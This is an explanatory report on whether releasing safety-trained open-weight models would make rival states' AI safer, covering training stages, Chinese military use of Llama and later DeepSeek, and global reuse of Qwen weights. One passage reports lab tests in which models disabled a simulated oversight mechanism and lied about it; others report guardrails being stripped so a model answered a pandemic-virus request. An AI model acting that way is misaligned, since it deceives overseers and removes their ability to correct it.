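# Releasing safety-trained open-weight AI models for rival states to build on

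## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

One proposal for reducing the danger of an AI race between states is to release safety-trained open-weight models for rivals to build on. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Under the proposal, a state that takes AI safety seriously, or a company based there, publishes a capable, safety-trained model. Rival programs, meaning civilian or military AI efforts that competing states run or back, then build on that model instead of training their own from scratch. Their systems inherit some of its safety, even if the people in charge would never have funded safety work themselves.

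The proposal assumes that states in an AI race cut corners on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The rival might win, the contest might set off a war, and humans might lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. They argued that racing makes loss of control more likely because it risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes the same pressure more cautiously, saying that countries may have to trade safety measures against speed, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Part of this is still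 a forecast, since Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

The strongest form of the argument is about cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a program in a hurry will build on an existing model if it can. If the best free model is also a safe one, the rival gets the safety work without deciding to do it, and removing it would take effort. The releasing state doesn't need a treaty, inspections or trust. It also has a selfish reason to act, because a highly capable system that escaped control in a rival's data center could spread copies of itself through the internet, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and those copies would not be confined to the rival's territory.

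### Weights and the stages of training

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through billions of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the multipliers in these calculations, and they begin as random numbers. Training compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The numbers in the finished file are unlabeled, with no "safety" block that a developer could lock, so anyone who can change the weights can in principle change the model's safety too.

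*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. A rival can alter such a model freely but cannot retrace how its maker trained it. The maker cannot recall the weights once they are released, and licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

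Few developers describe their training in enough detail to show how long each stage takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, ran over 5.5 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then a short stage that taught the model to handle long documents. These steps together took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine more. The developers had the model imitate good example answers, then trained it to favor the better of two answers, and finally rewarded it for outputs that passed a check. The whole run would have cost about $2.75 million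 at market prices for the chips, which is very little by the standards of the leading companies. Roughly five-sixths of the time went into stages that a rival skips by downloading the result.

"Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialized data than pretraining and more data than post-training, so that $|D_{\text{pre}}| > |D_{\text{mid}}| > |D_{\text{target}}|$, where $D$ is the dataset of each phase. The same paper describes training as a sequence of phases, each with a dataset $D_i$ and an objective $J_i$, in which phase $i$ starts from the weights produced by phase $i-1$. In these terms, the developer runs phases $0$ to $N$, and a rival that downloads the model adds phase $N+1$. The proposal depends on how much of what the developer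 trained into the model remains after that phase.

### What "aligned base model" can mean

Pretraining and midtraining produce a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may write five more, as if continuing an exam paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited for specific, practical applications. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has further trained to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish both, while others withhold the base model, as Alibaba did with the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3, which Ettinger and colleagues use as a comparison.

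In everyday use, "base model" is looser and covers any model that somebody builds on. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation of the main website for sharing open-weight models, asks anyone who uploads a derivative (a model made by changing the weights of a released one) to fill in a "base_model" field. Its example is Zephyr-7B-beta, which is itself a chat model fine-tuned from an earlier release. "Starting model" is a clearer name for whichever released model a developer builds on.

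A call to release an "aligned base model" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean publishing a well-behaved instruct model and hoping that rivals start from it, or publishing a base model in the strict sense, one that already behaves well before any post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to produce the second kind by changing the pretraining text. If the safety comes from post-training and the developer also publishes the base model, a rival can start from the base model and never encounter the safety. If it comes from pretraining, every version starts with at least some of it, and the rival has to train it out or pick another starting model.

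Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It starts from the released weights and produces a derivative. A rival can also borrow from a model without taking its weights, through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation therefore works on closed models too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who managed it with as few as 1,000 examples. DeepSeek combined the two methods by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1, producing a model that builds on Alibaba's weights and has some of R1's way of reasoning. Distillation is a problem for the proposal because the student mostly learns what the chosen outputs show, and a thousand worked mathematics problems contain few refusals to imitate.

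### Refusals, dispositions and absent knowledge

"Safety" covers at least three different things that weights might carry, and they guard against different dangers.

Refusals are the most familiar result of safety training. A safety-trained model declines to help with a biological weapon. It may well still have the knowledge in its weights, but it has learned not to give it out. Tech Policy Press reports a test in which Andrew Yoon, director of research at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make a dangerous virus and said he wanted to start a pandemic. The model, whose guardrails had been removed beforehand, answered him.

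Dispositions are how a model tends to act when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it reports its mistakes honestly, keeps to the limits of its task, and lets people correct it or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. A model with better dispositions would have left the mechanism alone. Training can shift these tendencies, at least in small models. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and found that adding synthetic documents about AI behaving well cut a score for misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

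Absent knowledge means that a model is safer because it never learned dangerous material. For example, a developer can remove documents about biological threats from the pretraining text. An attacker who then strips out the model's refusals gains much less, because the model cannot give a good answer.

Refusals and absent knowledge bear mainly on misuse, where a person wants the model's help to do harm. Dispositions bear on loss of control, where the system itself acts against the intentions of the people running it. The two risks overlap, since a runaway system is less dangerous if it knows no virology, but the distinction matters greatly for this proposal because the race argument is about a rival's own AI escaping control. A rival program could keep every refusal and still lose control of its system, or it could delete them all, put the model to work on weapons, and have a system that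 reliably does what its operators want. Much of the debate over open weights concerns refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the removal of safeguards chiefly as a route to malicious use. Evidence about refusals is therefore of limited use in judging the race argument.

### Who has argued for it

Simon Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, comes closest to the full proposal. The article, published in September as Xi Jinping arrived at the White House for a summit, urged the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Hedlin argues that an American ban would leave the world using Chinese models, because open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones and companies like being able to modify them and keep their data at home. The United States has the researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's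 computing capacity, and in Hedlin's view could use them to remove dangerous capabilities from open-weight models and build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. New releases would then spread those safeguards. Hedlin wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety.

Hedlin intends these releases mostly for third countries. For China itself, Hedlin favors sharing safety methods, as America did when it helped with Soviet nuclear safety, and negotiations, which would be easier if both governments had comparable models to regulate. Both are quite different from Chinese programs building on American weights. Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so a Chinese program has good starting models at home.

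Companies have argued for open weights on different grounds. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which accompanied the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, presents the release as a way to get other countries to build on "democratic rails". The aim is to gain influence with allies and "swing states" that might otherwise choose what it calls autocratic AI. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues for American open weights on the grounds of national leadership and the spread of AI through the economy. Open releases could achieve all of these goals without making a rival's military program any safer.

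*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, aims to make rivals' AI safer by having states publish their alignment methods, meaning the code, training procedures and tests they use to keep AI under control, while keeping their capabilities secret. It argues that these methods help a state keep control of its own AI but give it no advantage over other states, so a state gives up almost nothing by sharing them. The essay concedes that the line between alignment and capability is blurry, since some alignment techniques also make models more useful, and suggests redacting the details that would help most with capability. Because the essay proposes sharing methods rather than weights, a rival would gain little capability but would have to choose to apply the methods, at its own expense and in the middle of a race. Safety-trained weights already have the methods applied,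 but publishing them also gives the rival the model's capabilities.

### Four conditions

For released weights to make a rival's AI safer on balance, four things have to be true together.

1. The rival adopts the weights. Its program has to start from the released model, in preference to its own models, another country's, or a student distilled from a closed one.
2. The weights carry relevant safety. For the race argument this means dispositions above all, and they have to be present in the version that the rival actually downloads.
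3. The safety survives what the rival does next. Retention is the share of a starting model's measured safety that remains in the derivative. A rival may erode it by accident, through ordinary fine-tuning, or on purpose, and in the second case the outcome also depends on tamper resistance: how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails.
4. The gain exceeds what the release gives away. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists, among the reasons states hesitate to work together even on safety research, the risk that it advances a rival's capabilities as a side effect. With published weights this is no side effect, because the capability is what draws the rival to the model in the first place.

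## Chinese military researchers' use of Llama, and their move to Chinese models

The best-documented case of a rival's military building on American weights involves Llama, the family of open-weight models that Meta began releasing in February 2023. Although Meta wasn't trying to make Chinese military AI safer, the case is the closest thing to a test of the first condition, adoption, because Chinese military researchers could choose among several models and some chose an American one.

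### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, mid-2024) described ChatBIT, a chat model for analysing news, social media and other public material for military purposes. Four of the six authors worked at two Beijing universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers wanted a specialised model because existing ones produced fabricated information too often for intelligence work.

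The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on them. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites the ChatBIT paper in describing the technique of Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

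$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and $r$ is small. Many of the matrices in a 13-billion-weight Llama measure 5,120 by 5,120. With $r = 8$, a common choice, training adjusts 81,920 numbers for each of them instead of 26 million, which puts the work within reach of a university laboratory.

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chat model that another group had fine-tuned from a 13-billion-weight Llama. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two families of metrics that score an answer by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT came out 2.4 points ahead on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points ahead on three versions of ROUGE. Cheung also describes two of the paper's examples. In one, ChatBIT accurately described the work of the United States Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. In the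 other, ChatBIT explained a Chinese measure of weapons' effectiveness in more depth. The gains in the scores are modest, and BLEU and ROUGE are crude measures, because an answer can share many words with the reference and still be false. They also don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly.

Pomfret and Pang, whose Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* made the case widely known, could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. Its developers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not specify whether it had entered service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that they had added much capability. She was probably right, since even at a generous 1,000 tokens per record, the new data would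 be a ten-thousandth of the trillion tokens on which Meta trained the original 13-billion-weight model. The small dataset is encouraging for the proposal because it means that nearly everything in ChatBIT came from Meta. A rival that adds so little is less likely to disturb the behavior its model inherits, though a little training aimed at a specific behavior can still do a lot of damage.

Meta said any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable use policy. Pomfret and Pang quote the terms as prohibiting use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers" because they are hard to enforce. A state that wanted rivals to build on its models would have to drop a ban like this or count on rivals ignoring it.

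### The starting model had little safety to pass on

Published accounts disagree about which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung describes the 13-billion-weight model as "based on Llama 2", but cites the paper that introduced the original and gives the original's training figure of one trillion tokens, half of Llama 2's. Another copy of the Reuters story, in Profit, says only that the model was an earlier Llama 13B. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote "LLaMA-13B", using the capitals that Meta dropped for Llama 2. The researchers more likely used the original, but this isn't certain because many people kept writing "LLaMA" after Llama 2 appeared.

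Meta released the original LLaMA only as base models, without training them to refuse anything. It released Llama 2 both as base models and as chat models with extensive safety training. If ChatBIT was built on the original, it had no refusals or other deliberately trained dispositions to inherit. If it was built on Llama 2, it could have inherited Meta's safety training only through a chat model, and the paper's abstract doesn't indicate that the researchers used one. Any caution ChatBIT showed probably came from its 100,000 military dialogues.

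ChatBIT is therefore evidence that a military research group will adopt foreign weights. It can't show whether safety carries over to the new model, because the original weights had hardly any.

### Radar jamming, simulated forces and policing

Cheung also found that researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, had adapted Llama 2 to set the general strategy for jamming an enemy radar in simulated air combat. Reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, made tactical adjustments in real time. The combination raised the reward score by roughly 25–31%. This is a larger effect than ChatBIT's, but the score measures success in a simulation, not against a real radar.

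Researchers at an institute under NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer that the United States has sanctioned, explored using Llama 2 to run simulated forces, the computer-controlled units in a military exercise. The model would interpret the battlefield, choose actions that suited the mission and write scripts for the units to follow. One diagram shows a training loop for the 70-billion-weight version. In Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, researchers were studying how Llama-based models could help the police by summarising incidents, classifying events and extracting information from reports. Cheung presents this as research, not a system in daily use.

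The main problem these researchers found with Llama was that its training text was too general to teach it much about military strategy and included too little Chinese. They responded by adding military dialogues, operational data and feedback from military personnel, and they compressed models to run on weaker hardware. Some also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its training. American companies use this technique to teach refusals, but these researchers used it to make a model behave suitably in simulated military exercises. Cheung mentions no attempt to keep or remove Meta's safety training. The researchers probably gave it little thought, and the proposal would benefit from roughly that inattention in a rival. However, these projects provide no measurement of how much of the safety training remained afterwards.

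### Chinese models alongside Llama, then in its place

Chinese military developers never relied on Llama alone. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, traced the models named in patents, company announcements and procurement records. DataExa, a defense contractor, announced a "military large model" in late 2023. Its development platform included Llama, but the intelligence chatbot in the interface it showed ran on ChatGLM, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu. In October 2024, two months after the NORINCO researchers presented their work on Llama 2, another NORINCO institute applied for a patent on an intelligence model that it planned to fine-tune from a model based on ChatGLM.

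Patent applications from the PLA itself still cited Llama that autumn. The National University of Defense Technology proposed to process satellite imagery with models including Llama 2 7B. In December 2024 the Academy of Military Science applied to patent a method for turning English-language websites into Chinese intelligence briefs. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, was among the inventors. The application lists Llama alongside ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and several other models. The list may be meant partly to make the patent broad, but it suggests that by then a ChatBIT author regarded Llama as one of several interchangeable models.

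DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Haver found the first reference to DeepSeek in military procurement records in February. By late May there were more than 150 references, counting repeat mentions of the same documents, and far fewer to ChatGLM or Qwen. A Reuters review carried by the Taipei Times in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. The totals differ because each review used its own sample. Only Haver and Reuters compared DeepSeek with other Chinese models, and both found that DeepSeek appeared far more often.

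*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. One unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, support propaganda and "psychological attack", and carry out simulated intrusions on a cyber training range.

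By 2026 the choice of Chinese models had widened. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records in a report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published that November. In January the military sought servers for a command system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek. A notice in May called for four families of Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax, to work on an internal network with no connection to the internet. Open-weight models suit such a network because the military can copy the files onto its own machines and never contact the company that made them. Llama would meet this requirement just as well, but the notice did not list it.

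### What tenders and papers can show

A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, not whether a contractor delivered it, whether it worked or whether anyone used it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they studied closely had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which points to experiments and prototypes. The collection contained no request for a major weapons system. It also excluded classified requests, so it could understate serious military use as easily as it could exaggerate casual interest. Cheung and Lau report that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, of which only a small number concern AI.

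Some evidence comes closer to showing actual use. TRS, a Chinese data company, said in its annual report that "multiple defense departments" and two military universities were customers for an intelligence model that Haver's study links to DeepSeek. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled a military vehicle that, according to Reuters, ran on DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks autonomously. Haver warns that companies have reason to exaggerate such claims, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products it found existed. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

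McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Their documents support only the weaker claim that many units want these models and some are probably trying them, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the article that procurement records don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. The military's own researchers are divided over the models. According to Cheung and Lau, some complained that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms and that V3 sometimes produced unstable or overly aggressive tactical suggestions.

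The evidence for Llama is more limited because it consists of papers and patents, which cover only researchers who had something to publish. A switch is also harder to establish because Llama appears mainly in research and DeepSeek mainly in purchasing. Publication delays make the dates less certain too. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that Chinese academic and military journals take one to two years to publish completed work, so some experiments with Llama from 2024 may only just have appeared. But military researchers were publishing papers on DeepSeek by mid-2025, so the change is visible in research as well as in tenders.

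### How long adoption lasted

On this evidence, Chinese military researchers made noticeable use of Llama for a little under two years, from some time in 2023 until about the end of 2024. Civilian laboratories followed a similar course. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI notes that many Chinese developers first built on Llama and its architecture but did not rely on American-trained models for long. Researchers adopted Llama quickly, without needing encouragement, and used it less once good Chinese models were free to download.

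Whether a better American model could win the researchers back depends on why they moved. Quality and cost were part of the reason. Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers praised DeepSeek for needing less computing power and for running on Chinese chips. If those were the only reasons, a good enough American release might bring some of them back. But the researchers also presented DeepSeek as a way to gain "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology, and a better American model would not reduce that dependence.

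The PLA's requests for computer chips suggest that it is willing to set aside its preference for domestic technology when a foreign product is clearly better. Many of the procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, yet military units continued to ask for advanced Nvidia chips, including some under American export controls. American open-weight models currently have no such advantage over Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the November report, found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete with Chinese models on price and performance, even for American companies.

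Some Chinese researchers also object to the values that foreign models may carry, and a better release would not answer that objection and might strengthen it. Haver cites a 2024 article in which researchers at the People's Public Security University of China warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work unnoticed. They were writing about a closed American service and did not speak for the PLA, but their fear is close to the proposal's aim of spreading a foreign developer's values through a useful tool. A government that advertised its models as a way to shape a rival's AI would confirm this suspicion, so the proposal probably works best unannounced.

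Chinese military researchers still use American models, but the models' role has changed. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story on more than 80 papers and patents, describes widespread distillation. In one case, researchers from a PLA unit in Beijing considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. This gave the unit a model that could summarise code without using American weights. Anthropic, whose Claude models other researchers covered in the story had used, told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards.

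American weights may also reach the PLA under a Chinese name. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with two models, one of which it called "DeepSeek-70B". This was most likely DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory still planned to use a derivative of a safety-trained American model months after mentions of Llama had dwindled, and may not have thought of it as American.

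## Worldwide reuse of Qwen and DeepSeek weights

Chinese military researchers built on Llama, but most borrowing now runs the other way, with developers around the world building on Chinese models. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on its site, 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times the number for Llama alone. Google's models had 82,506. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, notes that most American releases with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese models.

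Alibaba reports larger figures than Hugging Face does. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported the company's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this with Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year, about a third lower. Some of the difference may come from downloads on ModelScope, Alibaba's distribution site, which Hugging Face cannot count. The number of derivatives also depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Qwen comes first on any of these counts, and Hugging Face recorded only 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026.

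### Downloads, derivatives and deployment

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a large model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds one. Small models therefore dominate the totals, although the race argument concerns large ones. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

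*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and excluded other kinds, such as models that only produce images. It counted 942 million Qwen downloads from November 2023 to March 2026, less than half of what Hugging Face counted for the first seven months of 2026. Rapid growth explains some of the gap, and the report's narrower selection probably explains much of the rest.

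Derivatives are better evidence that people are building on a model, because somebody has made and published a new version. But many of these versions are only repackaged. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. Derivatives that companies keep to themselves aren't counted.

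Deployment, meaning actual use, is the hardest to observe. Lambert and Brand used data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models. Among the ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and they use models without changing them.

The same model can rank high on one of the three measures and low on another. Llama had fallen out of OpenRouter's top ten by August 2025, yet Meta's models were still the starting point for 11% of new derivatives the following February. DeepSeek has comparatively few derivatives, but it handled 31% of the OpenRouter text in January 2026 and accounts for 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion weights. A rival program could likewise train a released model further or run it unchanged. Running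 it unchanged keeps all of the model's safety, which further training might not.

### When Chinese models overtook American ones

Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion and the American 723 million. Cumulative totals lag behind changes in which models people choose, however, because they still include every download from Llama's most popular years. New derivatives of Chinese models began to outnumber those of American models sooner, in early 2025, according to US government data reproduced in *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

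In December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Developers switched to Chinese starting models within a few months, and the download totals caught up in the summer. This order is consistent with developers following quality. Chinese military researchers also began to move away from Llama around December 2024.

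The lead in new derivatives has already changed twice. Europe's share was 58% in January 2024, thanks to the French company Mistral, and 4% two years later. Llama took the lead during 2024, and by February 2026 the Chinese share was 70%, almost all of it Qwen. Hugging Face estimates that active interest in a release lasts about six weeks on average, and organisations that stop updating their models tend to fall behind quickly. A state that wanted rivals to keep building on its safety-trained models would therefore have to go on releasing good ones.

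It could probably find users if it did. Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size and age by calculating

$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)},$$

where $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads that model $m$ has received $t$ days after release, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class $b$ had received at the same age. A score above 1 would put a model in the top ten of its class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model, scored 20.31 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. By late May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as any other model in its class.

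These worldwide figures don't count users in China separately. Hugging Face observes that developers tend to prefer models from their own region, which often handle their languages better. That preference would put an American release at a disadvantage in China, and it matches the military researchers' complaint that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

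The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (November 2026) contains the best-documented cases of American companies building on Chinese weights. It describes the House committees' inquiry into how American companies had built Chinese open-weight models into their consumer products. The inquiry began in April with letters to companies, three of which supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

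Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, tried models from at least six Chinese developers. The company approved 25 families of Chinese models and used them in ways it called "non-trivial", which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That is a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, so many of these uses were probably experiments. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others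 almost immediately.

Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, went furthest, building Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers saw only Anysphere's name until an independent developer identified the underlying model. Accounts of the investigation call Moonshot's model a "base model", which could mean either a model without instruction training or simply the model Composer 2 was built on. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Moonshot published Kimi K2 in both base and instruct versions, so the term alone does not establish whether Composer 2 began with any of Moonshot's safety training.

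The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three examples can't show how common the practice is. Spending records wouldn't show it either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one. The committees' chairmen also weren't neutral, since they were arguing for a national effort to build American alternatives. But the basic facts, which came largely from the companies themselves, show that large firms will build products around a foreign competitor's weights when those weights are good and free.

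The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company adopting a model also takes on the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of those who trained it, and that adapted and renamed copies carry the original's behavior into other products. This is the chairmen's main worry, and it is close to the main hope behind releasing safety-trained models for rival states to build on. If the committee is right, whatever safety behavior Alibaba and Moonshot trained into their models is already reaching American customers. But this depends on the behavior surviving customization, and the company examples include no measurements of whether it does.

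### National programs

Some governments have made the same choice. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI program decided to build its flagship language model on Qwen3. Earlier models in the program's SEA-LION series, designed for Southeast Asian languages, were built on Llama and Google's Gemma. The Qwen version has 32 billion weights, and Alibaba did not release the Qwen3 base model at that size. Unless Alibaba supplied it privately, Singapore's developers must have started from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained, including any safety training.

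The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, founded by the United Arab Emirates, released a reasoning model called K2 Think in September 2025 with the Emirati technology group G42. The developers started from the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 and did their own post-training, so the model inherited none of the refusals that Alibaba later taught its instruct model. A rival could do the same with any American release that included the base model. It would probably do so without thinking about safety, because capable teams often prefer a base model when they intend to do the post-training themselves.

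Neither country is a rival of China in an AI race, so both cases are weaker evidence for the proposal than the Chinese military's use of Llama. They do show that national prestige doesn't always rule out foreign weights. But according to Hugging Face, South Korea launched an initiative in 2025 that named five national champions, including LG and Naver, to produce competitive domestic models. A state that regards AI as a matter of sovereignty and can afford its own program may well act more like South Korea, and a state racing for military advantage is likely to fit that description.

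### Why developers choose a starting model

Observers mostly agree on what attracts developers to Chinese weights, though they rank the reasons differently. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* puts performance first and licences, sizes and documentation second, noting that Chinese open models have been the smartest available on most benchmarks for over a year. Bot Mutiny cites a recent example from the House report, in which the best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because most people who want an open model take the best one.

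Meinhardt and colleagues give less weight to rankings. They say DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appealed because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models did better. Developers also considered whether a model would run on the equipment they already had. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) also cites price, since Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors for access to their best models. These accounts are compatible if developers first rule out models they can't afford or run, and then choose the best of the rest.

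Licences matter because a company doesn't want to build a product on a model it may later have no right to use. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion weights that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% had the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Both licences allow people to use, modify and redistribute a model commercially. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights to research use, then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Some recent large releases have tighter terms again, and the House committees reported that new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

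Qwen's range of sizes also gives it an advantage that a single impressive model would not have. A developer can test an idea on a model small enough for a laptop, then move to a larger Qwen model that works in much the same way. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen as a family that covers many sizes and tasks and that developers repeatedly reuse as a component.

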